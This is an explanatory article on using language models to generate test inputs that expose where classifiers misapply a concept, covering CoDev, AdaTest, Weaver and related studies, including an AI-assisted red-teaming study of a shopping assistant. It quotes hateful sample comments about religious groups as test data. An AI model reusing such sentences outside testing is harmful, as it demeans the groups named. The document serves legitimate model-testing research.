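# Using One Language Model to Map the Edges of Another Model's Concepts

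## What is the edge of a concept, and why test a model there?

Boundary testing checks whether a model applies a concept, such as "toxic" or "permitted refund", the way the people responsible for that concept intend. The tester looks for inputs where the model's label differs from the intended one, especially where a small change to the input should change the label. Writing these inputs by hand is slow, so testers now often use a large language model, a program trained on a lot of text to produce new text on request.

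Suppose a website operator wants to remove comments that abuse people for their religion but keep comments that criticise religion itself. The operator installs a toxicity classifier, a model that labels comments, and has a second model write comments that the classifier might mislabel. The operator is the owner of the concept, because it decides what counts as toxic. The classifier is the target of the test, and the model that writes the comments is the generator.

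Real owners draw this line in different places. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, bans direct attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions" and lists religious affiliation among the characteristics it protects. It counts allegations of stupidity as insults. Meta therefore removes "Muslims are stupid" but normally allows "Islam is a stupid religion", unless it judges that the attack on the belief is likely to contribute to imminent harm, intimidation or discrimination against believers. The UK government's *A Definition of Anti-Muslim Hostility*, non-statutory guidance from March 2026, also protects ridicule of Islam. But it counts stereotyping Muslims as hostility only where the speaker intends to encourage hatred, so the words "Muslims are stupid" are not enough on their own to decide the label.

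Meta could have drawn its line elsewhere. The slides for Facebook's *Attacks on Concepts v. People* (2021), an internal policy debate, set out four options after six working groups and 115 outside consultations. Staff recommended judging attacks on concepts by context. Another option would have removed all attacks on religion, including "Islam is a stupid religion." The English language doesn't determine which option is right, so a classifier can be excellent at English and still draw the line where Meta doesn't want it.

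### A range of inputs and a label for each

The formal definition used here comes from Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, the paper that introduced a testing system called CoDev. A concept has two parts:

- a probability distribution P over inputs, which gives the range of the concept: an input x belongs to it if P(x) > 0;
- a labelling function f, which gives the label f(x) that the owner wants for each input.

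In the example, P covers comments about religions and their followers. A complaint about parking falls outside P, so labeling it wrongly is a fault in some other concept. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) defines a concept in nearly the same way, as a domain plus a function on it. Under that definition, a string outside the domain is neither a positive nor a negative example. The distribution P also describes how often different comments occur, so a tester can ask how common an error is as well as whether it exists.

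Owners can rarely write down P or f. Khani and Ribeiro assume only that a user can supply a few examples, tell whether a new input belongs to the concept, and label it.

Let t(x) be the target's label for an input x. The divergence region is the set of inputs in the concept's range where t(x) ≠ f(x). It contains the comments that the target flags but the owner would allow, and those that the target passes but the owner would remove. The target's error rate on the concept, δ, is the probability that an input drawn from P falls in this region.

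### Three boundaries

A decision boundary is the line in the space of inputs where a judge, human or model, switches from one label to another. Text has no natural measure of distance, so "near the boundary" needs a definition. For a model that returns a score, an input is near the boundary when its score is close to the threshold for flagging. For a person, an input is near the boundary when a small edit would change the verdict. For example, "Islam is a stupid religion" and "Muslims are stupid" differ by only a few words but fall on opposite sides of Meta's boundary.

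The owner, the target and the generator each have a boundary. The generator learned some notion of toxicity in training, and this shapes what it writes when someone requests a borderline comment. There is good evidence that two models' boundaries differ. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran the same 1.3 million template sentences, covering 125 social groups, through seven moderation systems. Hateful sentences about Christians scored 0.970 on average with Mistral's moderation service and 0.588 with GPT-4o. Scores alone prove little because each system may use its own scale, but the researchers also estimated the score at which each system began to flag a sentence. For the general-purpose language models, that threshold varied with the group named. The templates are crude and the systems date from 2024 and early 2025, but a tester still has no reason to assume that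 a generator and a target agree about religion, or that either agrees with the owner.

Searching for errors only where the target is unsure misses the errors it makes with confidence. The table illustrates this with invented scores, where the target flags anything above 0.5.

| Comment | Owner's label | Target's label (score) | Generator's label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Church's rules on divorce are cruel" | acceptable | acceptable (0.47) | acceptable | uncertain, right |
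| "I was glad to leave Islam" | acceptable | toxic (0.54) | acceptable | uncertain, wrong |
| "My Muslim neighbours brought us soup" | acceptable | toxic (0.93) | acceptable | confident, wrong |
| "Count the spoons when the Catholics leave" | toxic | acceptable (0.05) | acceptable | confident, wrong |
| "Hindus are vermin" | toxic | toxic (0.98) | toxic | confident, right |

A search guided by the target's uncertainty finds the comments about divorce and about leaving Islam, but the target misclassifies only one of them. The search misses the comments about soup and spoons, which the target gets badly wrong with scores far from the threshold. The generator also would not produce the spoons comment as an example of abuse, because it makes the same mistake as the target.

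Confident errors of this sort are easy to find. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, found that they rely disproportionately on identity words, which makes it hard for them to tell harmful from benign text about the same group. Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral's service gave *positive* sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan scores above 0.99, far above its apparent threshold of 0.629. They count these as false positives, but an owner who bans praise of hate groups would call the same verdicts correct, so whether even a score of 0.99 is an error depends on whose concept is being applied. Asking a language model how sure it is does not help much either. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) found that the models they tested on hate speech were so overconfident that their own reports of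 certainty were unreliable.

We can show without an experiment that the edge is still the right place to look. Suppose we take a comment on which the owner and the target agree, and edit it step by step until they disagree. Because there are only two labels, exactly one of them must have changed its label at the step where the disagreement began. The border of the region where they disagree is therefore made up of parts of the owner's boundary and parts of the target's. An error can be far from the target's boundary, as the spoons comment is, but edits that make such a comment harmless will cross the owner's boundary without changing the target's label. Testing only at the target's edge misses the parts of the border that lie on the owner's boundary.

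### Why random sampling is wasteful

The obvious alternative is to draw inputs at random from P, have the owner label them and compare. Suppose owner and target differ on 1 input in 200, so that the target is 99.5% accurate. An owner who labels 200 random inputs will find one error on average. The chance of finding none at all is

(1 − δ)ⁿ = (199/200)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) uses the same expression to bound the risk that a wrong hypothesis survives a series of random checks. To bring that risk below 5% here, the owner must label 598 inputs. At half a minute each, this takes about five hours and gives the owner a good chance of seeing at least one mistake.

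We also learn little from a single mistake about what went wrong. If one confusion, such as between leaving a religion and insulting it, accounts for a tenth of the target's errors and occurs once in 2,000 inputs, a random sample of 200 labeled inputs will miss it 90% of the time. Errors do cluster this way. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) compared identical hateful statements aimed at different groups and found two models that missed the ones about women more often, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. High overall accuracy can hide such a gap.

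The figure of 1 in 200 applies only if the owner can sample just the comments about religion. If one comment in 50 on the website concerns religion, the errors make up 1 in 10,000 of all comments.

Random sampling still has the advantage of estimating δ, which no directed search can do. If a generator writes 100 comments and the target gets 30 wrong, the owner learns about 30 errors but almost nothing about how often users will meet them.

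### Learning by asking

The idea of choosing which examples to ask about is much older than language models. In a 1988 paper, Angluin studied a learner that tries to identify an unknown set by questioning an oracle, an idealised source of answers. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular element is in the set. In an equivalence query, it proposes a whole set and asks whether that set is the right one. If not, the oracle returns a counterexample, an element that belongs to one of the two sets but not the other.

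Angluin illustrates this with poker. The unknown concept is "the first hand beats the second", and the learner proposes "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". A pair of twos against a pair of jacks is a counterexample, because the first hand fits the description but loses. A queen-high hand against a jack-high hand is also a counterexample, because the first hand doesn't fit the description but wins. The set of all such counterexamples is the divergence region. Testing a target amounts to making an equivalence query, which means asking whether the classifier matches the owner's concept and, if not, where they differ.

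An owner can answer membership queries, one comment at a time. Angluin thought it unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer equivalence queries correctly and suggested random checks as a practical substitute, so the arithmetic above applies again. A generator is attractive because it might supply the counterexamples an owner cannot produce on demand. It may not find them quickly, since chosen questions save effort only when the concept has some structure to exploit. Angluin showed that if the unknown set is a single string of n binary digits, a learner using membership and equivalence queries may need 2ⁿ − 1 of them, which is more than a million for n = 20.

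Choosing its own questions can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Given one positive and one negative example with a single boundary between them, a learner can ask about the midpoint, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. Ten questions shrink the gap about a thousandfold. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) describes how, for straight-line boundaries in the plane, error falls only polynomially with the number of labels when the learner must pick its questions from an existing pool, but exponentially when it can make up its own. Which other kinds of concept allow such a gain is still partly conjecture.

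In 1992, Eric Baum and Kevin Lang tried the halving idea on people. It had worked well on artificial functions in their earlier paper, *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. The new task was to separate two handwritten digits, such as a 5 and a 7. Baum and Lang expected people to make mistakes if a program flashed one in-between image after another, so they let each person scan through the images with a mouse and click on one "right at the edge of recognizability". The method did worse than three standard algorithms that received extra real digits instead of these answers. It did better than a cut at a random angle, but worse than a baseline that used no human answers and cut the space halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes the experiment in detail.

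In effect, people's answers made the classifier worse than having no answers would have. Angluin and colleagues describe the images as random-looking blurs on which people responded very inconsistently, and add that people are generally inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. Bary objects to the common conclusion that made-up queries are useless in practice, because finding the border between two digits is an unnatural task and the algorithm made no use of additional ordinary examples. This is a fair defence of queries in general, but not of this way of making them, since averaging the pixels of a 5 and a 7 is not guaranteed to produce a digit.

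Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, warned that synthesised queries in language might amount to gibberish. To avoid this problem, many researchers proposed methods that select from real, unlabelled examples. A popular rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples nearest the model's own boundary. In one of Settles's demonstrations, with two overlapping clusters of points, a classifier reached 70% accuracy with 30 random labels and 90% with 30 labels chosen this way. The method assumes that the model already handles the rest of the space adequately, and a confident error violates that assumption. A pool of real examples also contains only what people happen to have written. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) reported no earlier attempt to construct synthesised queries in text, and its experiments used a trained model in place of the human expert.

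Language models solved the problem of legibility because they generate sentences people can read, unlike the blur between a 5 and a 7. Khani and Ribeiro generated sentences with GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and one of their pilot users worked on toxicity and Islam. The user began with "ISIS is violent" as non-toxic and "Muslims are violent" as toxic. The generated sentences included "Taliban is violent", "Dealing with Muslim countries can be tricky" and "Quron [sic] is a political manifesto". Such sentences are harder to label than to read, and all four people in the pilot eventually reached some where they could no longer say which label was right.

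## How do people steer a model that writes tests?

People steer a test-writing model mostly by showing it examples and choosing which of its suggestions to keep. AdaTest works this way, and several later tools build on it. Its forerunner was CheckList, a framework that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and three colleagues published in 2020. A CheckList user writes a template such as "I am a [adjective] [noun]", and a program fills the blanks to make many test sentences. But the user has to think of every template, and all the sentences from one template have the same structure. With AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) introduced in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, GPT-3 writes the tests and the user judges them.

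### The testing loop

A test in AdaTest is an input plus an expectation about the output. For a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral, one test might be that "I am a black woman" must not be labeled negative. The tester keeps tests in a tree of topics, like folders on a computer, so /Sensitive might contain /Sensitive/Racial and /Sensitive/Immigration. Each test has a failure score, which in this example is the probability the classifier assigns to "negative".

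Testing then goes round a loop:

1. The tester opens a topic. AdaTest picks seven of its tests, favouring those that the target fails or nearly fails, and writes them out as a list. The worst failures go last because the end of a prompt has the most influence on what GPT-3 writes.
2. GPT-3 adds one item to the list. AdaTest repeats this step 25 to 150 times from the same starting point, because the items in one long list tend to drift towards a single subject.
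3. AdaTest runs the new sentences through the target and sorts them by failure score.
4. The tester reads the top few, keeps those that are valid and on topic, and moves some into new subtopics. The tests that the tester keeps can appear in the next prompt.

GPT-3 continues a list that leans towards failures, so its continuations do too, even though the prompt doesn't tell it to find errors. To keep the prompts varied, AdaTest adds random noise when it chooses examples and penalises examples that resemble each other. If a topic is still empty, AdaTest borrows tests from neighbouring topics.

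A high failure score can mean that the target is wrong or that the expectation is wrong. AdaTest can't distinguish these cases, so the tester has to. Because the tester checks, GPT-3 doesn't need to be very accurate, as long as a reasonable share of the top suggestions are valid.

### From seed sentences to a bug

Ribeiro and Lundberg's main example tests Microsoft's Text Analytics service. It starts with the topic /Sensitive and a few CheckList sentences, such as "I am a black woman" and "My friend is a Christian pastor". These sentences had exposed no failures on this topic in commercial classifiers.

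The first round of suggestions included "I am a racial minority", which the service labelled negative. It also included "I am tired of being silenced", which really is negative, so the tester discarded it. The tester sorted the valid sentences into /Racial and /Immigration. The immigration topic had only borderline failures, so the tester opened it and requested more. The new suggestions included "I am an undocumented new hire", a neutral statement that the service wrongly labelled negative. Further rounds found confident errors in other topics, including "I am a cancer survivor" and "I am hard of hearing".

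The loop can also lead to a failure gradually. One participant in a later experiment began with "This is not good", which the classifier scored 0 for "positive". The participant then accepted three suggested complaints in turn, about pizza, Thai escargot and eggs, and the score rose to 0.28, then 0.6, then 0.94. The last complaint was "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which few people would consider harder to classify than the first sentence.

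### Where "5 to 10 times" comes from

Ribeiro and Lundberg claim that AdaTest makes users 5 to 10 times more effective at finding bugs. The 5 and the 10 come from separate experiments, both of which measured how many failures users found per minute.

In the first study, ten people with a background in machine learning tested a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an older language model used here to complete sentences. Each person did eight eight-minute tasks, some with AdaTest and some with CheckList, in random order. Each task started from four tests that the target model passed. CheckList users had an interface that matched AdaTest's, with live scores. After the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates, people had found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Many of these failures came from small variations that a template would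 miss. For instance, the classifier labeled "I really liked this place" correctly but labeled "I really like this place" neutral.

The tenfold gain comes from a study of 24 people in the United States with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective, a toxicity classifier, would flag. For each topic, they spent five minutes writing their own statements with a live score on the screen, then ten minutes using AdaTest. AdaTest always came second, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers set a loose upper limit of 2.5-fold on the gain from practice, based on how much people improved on their second topic without AdaTest. Even at that limit, AdaTest would still account for a fourfold gain.

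Both results are convincing evidence of speed. They are weaker evidence of how much of the concept the tests cover, because twenty failures of one kind score higher than five failures of five different kinds.

The political experiment also tested whether people can stand in for an owner whose views they don't share. Participants wrote statements for their own side and role-played the other side. Six other people then checked whether they could see themselves posting the statements that represented their politics. They approved statements written by members of their own side about twice as often as those written by people role-playing that side. A generator doesn't remove this problem, because the tester still decides which of its sentences are reasonable.

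### Do repairs introduce new errors?

Once the tester has collected enough failures, AdaTest's second loop uses them to repair the target model. The developers train it further on the tests, mixed with some of its original training data, and then test it again.

The first repair often causes new errors. Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a sentiment model on the sentences about immigration, and afterwards it often gave the label "neutral" even to strongly positive or negative sentences on the subject, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban". They wanted that sentence to be negative, so they added such cases and trained again. (Another owner might dispute the label, since opposing a ban on a group can also express support for the group.)

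The same thing happened with a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. It needed to learn that "How do I become more patient" and "How do I become less irritable" mean roughly the same thing. After training on pairs like this, it also wrongly matched "more British" with "less American", a mistake that another round of testing exposed.

The researchers repeated the loop for each of six troublesome topics about duplicate questions, testing and retraining until failures became hard to find, which took 2.83 rounds on average. They then ran a CheckList suite of 53 topics, counting a topic as failed if the model got more than 20% of its tests wrong. After retraining, the model passed 11 more topics and failed none that it had passed before. Its accuracy on a separate, harder set of question pairs rose from 44.4% to 53.8%, whereas training on CheckList's template sentences lowered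 it to 32.9%.

Still, the paper's abstract overstates the result by claiming that users fix bugs "without adding new bugs". Accuracy on ordinary question pairs fell from 91.9% to 91.1%, a small but statistically significant drop. The 20% threshold also misses some damage, since a topic whose error rate rose from 2% to 15% would still pass. The researchers got similar relative results with a 10% threshold, and they acknowledge that their tests may have missed new bugs.

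### Asking for a particular kind of test

With AdaTest, a tester who suspects a specific weakness has to find or write examples of it and hope that GPT-3 picks up the pattern. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) extended the tool in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*. Their version, AdaTest++, lets testers describe what they want in requests such as "Write sentences about friendship". It also keeps the whole topic tree visible, with counts of passes and failures, and adds a "Not sure" label for cases the tester can't decide.

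To help less experienced testers, the researchers observed how six experts on algorithmic harm worked and turned their strategies into fill-in prompts. One expert noticed that a sentiment classifier misclassified "They give their best effort, but they are always late" and suspected that the positive opening caused the error. A fill-in prompt lets the tester keep the first half of the sentence and have the generator supply a range of mild criticisms for the second. If the classifier fails on most of them, the suspicion looks right.

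Six practitioners at a technology company used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three looked for identity bias in Microsoft's sentiment classifier, and three looked for wrong answers from a chatbot that ran on GPT-3. They found 0.83 failures per minute on average. Earlier AdaTest users found between 0.6 and 2 per minute, but on easier tasks that came with a topic and starting tests. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the new features helped.

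The study is more useful as a record of what testers do. The generator wrote 80% of the failing tests for the classifier and 64% of those for the chatbot, but the ideas behind them often came from the testers' own lives. One tester tried arithmetic questions because a children's maths textbook was lying nearby, and found that the chatbot was bad at arithmetic.

People also looked mainly for evidence that they were right. Two testers who suspected that the chatbot was failing at arithmetic didn't save the questions it answered correctly. A third asked for sentences that showed bias against Mormons but never tried unbiased sentences about Mormons, so a failure could have come from the bias or from the mere mention of the group. A generator makes this habit more dangerous because it can produce examples that support almost any theory.

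### Letting a model propose what to test

AdaTest can suggest names for new topics, but its users tend to stay close to the failures they have already found. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) introduces Weaver, a tool meant to widen the search before anyone writes a test. The tester enters a seed, such as "online toxicity", and Weaver asks a language model questions about it, such as what types exist and how people do it. The questions are based on 25 relations from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. One answer for online toxicity is "spreading misinformation", which a tester thinking only of insults might miss.

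This produces far more topics than anyone wants to read, so Weaver starts by showing ten. It looks for a set S that is both varied and relevant, by trying to maximise

Σ d(i, j) + α Σ r(i),

where the first sum covers all pairs of topics in S and the second covers each topic in S. Here d(i, j) is the difference in meaning between two topics, r(i) is the relevance of a topic to the seed, and α sets the balance between variety and relevance. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so Weaver removes the weakest topic repeatedly until ten remain.

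Yang and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to test how well ChatGPT could identify a text's stance on feminism or climate change. Each student spent half an hour with Weaver and half an hour with a version of AdaTest in the same interface. With Weaver, they identified 57.6% more topics worth testing, and their topics fell into 47.7% more clusters of related ideas. But they found about 11 failing tests with either tool.

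The researchers expect Weaver's users to pull ahead in longer sessions, as others run out of ideas. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The topic count favours Weaver somewhat, because selecting a suggestion takes less effort than inventing a topic. The suggestions were also biased away from science and engineering, which students rarely explored with Weaver but explored more often without it.

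Weaver also needs a good seed. A developer building a tool to summarise code began with general seeds and got general suggestions. The suggestions became useful only after the developer narrowed the seed to the difficulties novice programmers have with data visualisation code. By then, the developer had done much of the thinking about what to test.

### What changes with stronger generators

More recent systems have the model do more of the work, including drafting judgements that AdaTest left to the person. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) describes a system for refining the instructions of applications that run on language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the current instructions and writes inputs for which they may not determine the right response. The user marks the target's mistakes and gives a reason for each, in their own words or by choosing one of two suggestions. Gemini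 then writes three similar inputs to check that the reason holds more widely, and drafts a change to the instructions.

Sixteen university students in South Korea used this system to write a policy for moderating comments, and did the same with a version in which they had to write the test comments and instructions themselves. They marked 51.9% of the test comments as failures with the full system, compared with 26.7% with the other version. Afterwards, they labelled 20 real comments according to their own policy. The moderation model's decisions matched their labels better when it used the instructions from the full system, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed violations and false alarms) of 0.69 instead of 0.56. Because the full system also helped to rewrite the instructions, we can't credit the whole gain to better test cases. Some students complained that the suggested comments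 were too alike.

Lee and Kahng also ran a simulation in which fixed rules replaced the user. Revising the instructions using only the failures raised accuracy from 40.3% to 42.8%. Adding the reasons and the similar cases raised it to 50.2%. This suggests that people who only mark answers right or wrong leave out much of what the system could use.

*Co-DETECT* (2025) goes further in drafting the rules, although it doesn't write test cases. An expert supplies 500 to 1,000 real texts and a rough set of labelling rules. Language models find texts that the rules don't settle, group them, and propose a rule for each group, which the expert can accept or edit. Nine of the ten people who tried it thought it could reveal cases they hadn't known about, and four worried that it would overlook some. Five of the ten were co-authors, so their opinions are weak evidence.

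The largest of these studies shows that problems can arise when a model also drafts the verdicts. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 students look for failures in a shopping assistant, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. The help consisted of suggested messages, a detector that flagged possible failures, and a draft report. With help, the average success rate per student rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average number of attack strategies each student tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3.

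However, the students decided what counted as a success, and in the assisted sessions they could see the detector's output when they did. The detector flagged 275 of 310 exchanges. In 264 of those, the student recorded the same type of failure as the detector, yet students counted only 51 of the 310 as successes. Apparently, many kept the suggested category even when they didn't accept the finding. They also submitted 150 of 160 draft reports unchanged. Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help, which would show how much of the improvement is real.

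The suggestions affected people's own writing as well. Messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted sessions and 4.4% in the others, so some students may have learned from the examples. But six said that the suggestions had narrowed their thinking. As a group, the students tried every strategy on the researchers' list even without help, so the generator spread known ideas to more people and didn't add new ones. One of four industry practitioners whom the researchers interviewed already saw the work differently: "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

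With better generators, people need to write fewer test sentences, but someone still has to suspect the right kind of failure. Take the comment "Count the spoons when the Catholics leave", which the imaginary toxicity classifier gives a score of only 0.05. If a tester sets up a topic for insinuations and expects its comments to be toxic, AdaTest will rank this one near the top because the target fails it so badly. In a topic of harmless remarks, AdaTest would rank the same comment near the bottom as an apparent pass, and the tester would probably never read it. CoDev relies less on such hunches because it searches for inputs on which two classifiers disagree.

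## How can disagreement between two classifiers guide the generator?

CoDev trains a small classifier on the owner's labels for one concept, then has the generator write inputs on which this classifier and the target disagree. The small classifier is called the local model because it covers only that concept, while the target is the global model because it has to handle everything else as well. When the owner labels a disputed input, the label shows that at least one of the two models is wrong. *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*, the final version of Khani and Ribeiro's paper, renames the system CoAlign but keeps the algorithm.

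The approach depends on the local model needing few labels. Khani and Ribeiro argue that a complicated function often looks simple over a small range, as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. A classifier for comments about religion can be simpler than one for every comment on a website, which must handle spam, sarcasm and football.

They illustrate this with points on a plane. The target has learned to separate two elongated clouds of points, and the owner's concept is a third, round cloud. The target's boundary divides the round cloud correctly except in one small region, which random sampling would seldom hit. But a straight line fitted to a handful of the owner's points is close to the right boundary, so the place to look for the target's mistakes is the area between this line and the target's boundary.

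AdaTest also steers GPT-3 towards apparent failures, but its tester has to specify the expected result. In CoDev, the local model provides the expected result, which changes as the owner labels more inputs.

### The algorithm, line by line

The owner starts with a few labelled examples, the dataset D. Let t(x) be the target's score for an input x, and ℓ(x) the local model's score. CoDev then works as follows:

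1. It trains the local model on D alone. The target starts out trained on its original data and on the data for any earlier concepts.
2. It picks examples from D for a prompt, with probability proportional to |t(x) − ℓ(x)|, and GPT-3 writes new inputs that resemble them.
3. It picks a batch of the new inputs, again in proportion to |t(x) − ℓ(x)|, and shows them to the owner. The owner rejects any that fall outside the concept and labels the rest, which join D.
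4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, it trains the local model on the larger D, and the target on D plus its earlier data. To save time, both models continue from their previous state.
5. If D grew during this round, CoDev returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops, and D is the result.

Suppose the website operator has labelled four of the comments from the earlier toxicity example. With invented scores for the local model, the first choice for the prompt would look like this:

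| Comment | Target's score | Local model's score | Difference | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My Muslim neighbours brought us soup" | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 53% |
| "I was glad to leave Islam" | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 27% |
| "The Church's rules on divorce are cruel" | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 20% |
| "Hindus are vermin" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0% |

GPT-3 will therefore receive the soup comment more often than the others and write more friendly remarks about religious neighbours. Uncertainty sampling would have ranked the soup comment near the bottom.

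Disagreement between the models doesn't show which one is wrong, so the owner has to decide. In one pilot user's work on sentiment and Islam, the target model wrongly labelled "Alice practices Islam daily" as negative, and the local model wrongly labelled "Alice is a radical Islamist" as neutral. The user's decision was useful in both cases because it corrected one of the models.

### A random walk through the concept

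Khani and Ribeiro describe generation as a random walk. Starting from an example x, GPT-3 writes a new input x′. The walk moves to x′ if it belongs to the concept; otherwise it stays at x and GPT-3 writes another input. In practice, the prompt can contain several examples. A longer prompt keeps GPT-3 closer to the concept but makes it explore less widely.

Ideally, the walk would visit each input as often as the concept's distribution P says it occurs. Khani and Ribeiro show that this happens in the long run if the concept has finitely many inputs, the walk can get from any input to any other and back in a finite expected time, and

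Σ P(x) W(x′ | x) = P(x′) for every x′,

where the sum covers all x in the concept and W(x′ | x) is the chance that the walk goes from x to x′. But the equation is just the definition of a distribution that the walk leaves unchanged, so it restates the goal. Nothing makes GPT-3 satisfy it. Imagine a concept with only two inputs, where the walk moves from the first to the second 30% of the time and back 10% of the time. It will spend three-quarters of its time at the second input, however rare that input is in real use. The owner's rejections keep the walk inside the concept but don't correct these proportions.

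To find errors, Khani and Ribeiro need only a weaker condition, which they call connectivity. Any two inputs in the concept must have a path between them where every step has a nonzero probability. Given enough time, the walk should then reach the regions where the target fails.

Connectivity is easy to satisfy, because a language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives almost any sentence some probability. But it doesn't guarantee much, because reaching a particular sentence could take longer than any owner will spend. If GPT-3 writes an insinuation like "Count the spoons when the Catholics leave" once in 100,000 comments, the insinuation is connected to the rest of the concept, but the owner will probably never see it.

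### When the search stops

CoDev stops when GPT-3 no longer produces inputs on which the two models disagree. Khani and Ribeiro assume the two models have converged by then, provided each round is large enough.

If 100 independently generated inputs contain no disagreement, the earlier formula for random checks implies that the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That rate applies only to what GPT-3 writes from the current prompts, which may differ a lot from what people post on the website. The stopping rule therefore assumes that the generator has reached every kind of input that matters.

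The two models can also agree on a wrong answer. To catch this, CoDev sometimes shows the owner inputs on which they agree, but does so less often as labelling continues. This safeguard appears in the paper's text but not in its pseudocode, and the experiments don't measure how many errors it catches. The schedule is also debatable, because once the models stop disagreeing, any remaining errors must be on inputs where they agree, and CoDev is by then checking those inputs least often.

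### Interference between concepts

Repairs made with AdaTest or CoDev can cause new errors. Khani and Ribeiro call it interference when teaching the target model one concept makes it worse at another. For example, training a sentiment classifier on many neutral sentences such as "I'm Muslim" may lead it to label "I love Islam" neutral.

CoDev keeps the local model for every finished concept, so it can check for such damage. After someone adds a new concept, CoDev reruns the same algorithm for each earlier one, and people need to label examples only if the target now disagrees with that concept's local model. To preserve the target's performance on its original training data, CoDev treats the original version of the target as another local model and retrains on the original examples where the old and new versions disagree most.

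Khani and Ribeiro argue that interference can help. If bananas were the only yellow things, both models could recognise them by colour alone, and nobody would notice. When another owner adds a concept for corn, colour is no longer enough, and the target has to learn what else distinguishes a banana. This is plausible for concepts that share features, but the experiments don't show how often it happens, and it can't help an owner who has only one concept.

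The interference check also assumes that every input has a single correct label. If one owner wants to remove "Muslims are stupid" and another wants to keep it, more data won't satisfy both. CoDev can reveal the dispute but has no method for settling it.

### An example with three numbers

Khani and Ribeiro analyse linear regression to explain why correct data can create disagreements. In their example, an input is a list of three numbers [x₁, x₂, x₃], and a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. If many sets of weights fit the data, the model uses the one with the smallest sum of squares. The concept covers only inputs whose first two numbers are equal.

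The local model has one training example, [1, 1, 0] with label 2. Fitting it requires w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are [1, 1, 0].

The target has to fit the same example and one from its base data, [0, 1, 1] with label 2. So it also needs w₂ + w₃ = 2, which makes w₁ and w₃ both equal to 2 − w₂. The sum of squares is then

2(2 − w₂)² + w₂²,

which is smallest at w₂ = 4/3. The target's weights are [2/3, 4/3, 2/3].

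Both models classify [1, 1, 0] correctly, but they disagree about [0, 0, 1], which also belongs to the concept because its first two numbers are equal. The local model predicts 0, while the target predicts 2/3 because the base example raised the target's third weight. If the owner labels [0, 0, 1] as 0, the target's w₃ must become 0. This forces w₂ = 2 and w₁ = 0, so its weights become [0, 2, 0].

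The two models still have different weights, but both now predict 2a for any input [a, a, b], so they agree on the whole concept after one question. If the owner had given the label 1 instead, both models would have been wrong and would have moved to [1, 1, 1].

Khani and Ribeiro prove a limit on how many such disagreements can arise. The limit is roughly the number of independent directions that the concept's examples leave open and that the base data affects but does not settle, which is one in this example. The proof assumes that the open directions have no effect on the correct label, so the local model is right from the start. It therefore limits how many disagreements it takes to teach the target what the local model already captures, but not how many it takes to find out what the owner wants. A second result adds up similar limits over several concepts, because new data for one concept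 can create conflicts with another.

### What the experiments found

Khani and Ribeiro first tested CoDev on the six duplicate-question topics where Ribeiro and Lundberg had already fixed errors with AdaTest. Starting from AdaTest's data, CoDev found about five kinds of error per topic that AdaTest had missed. For instance, the target model wrongly treated "How can I become a mysterious person?" and "How can I become someone with no mystery?" as duplicates. Because CoDev built on AdaTest's work, this result doesn't show that CoDev is faster.

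They then measured interference in two pairs of concepts. In the first pair, the original concept was that a positive person is the same as a person who isn't negative. The new concept was that adding a modifier changes a question, as in "a photographer" and "an accredited photographer". The second pair combined synonyms with phrases of the form "less X", which mean the same as "more" followed by the opposite of X.

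For each method, the researchers trained one model on the original concept and another on both the original and a new concept. They generated new inputs for the original concept, took 50 on which the two models disagreed, and judged whether adding the new concept had broken a correct answer or fixed a wrong one. They discarded inputs that were invalid, outside the concept or unclear. Since there are only two labels, every remaining case must be one or the other, so the number discarded is 50 minus the broken and fixed cases.

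| Pair | Data from | Broken | Fixed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites, then modifiers | CoDev | 7 | 5 | 38 |
| Opposites, then modifiers | AdaTest | 24 | 2 | 24 |
| Synonyms, then "less X" | CoDev | 9 | 20 | 21 |
| Synonyms, then "less X" | AdaTest | 18 | 18 | 14 |

The difference between 7 broken cases with CoDev and 24 with AdaTest is less impressive than it looks, because 38 of CoDev's 50 cases had no usable verdict. Among the clear cases in the first pair, the new concept did harm in 58% with CoDev's data and 92% with AdaTest's. In the second pair the figures are 31% and 50%, a gap that could be due to chance. We also can't tell from the table how often the new concept changed an answer overall, because the models disagreed on all 50 inputs by design.

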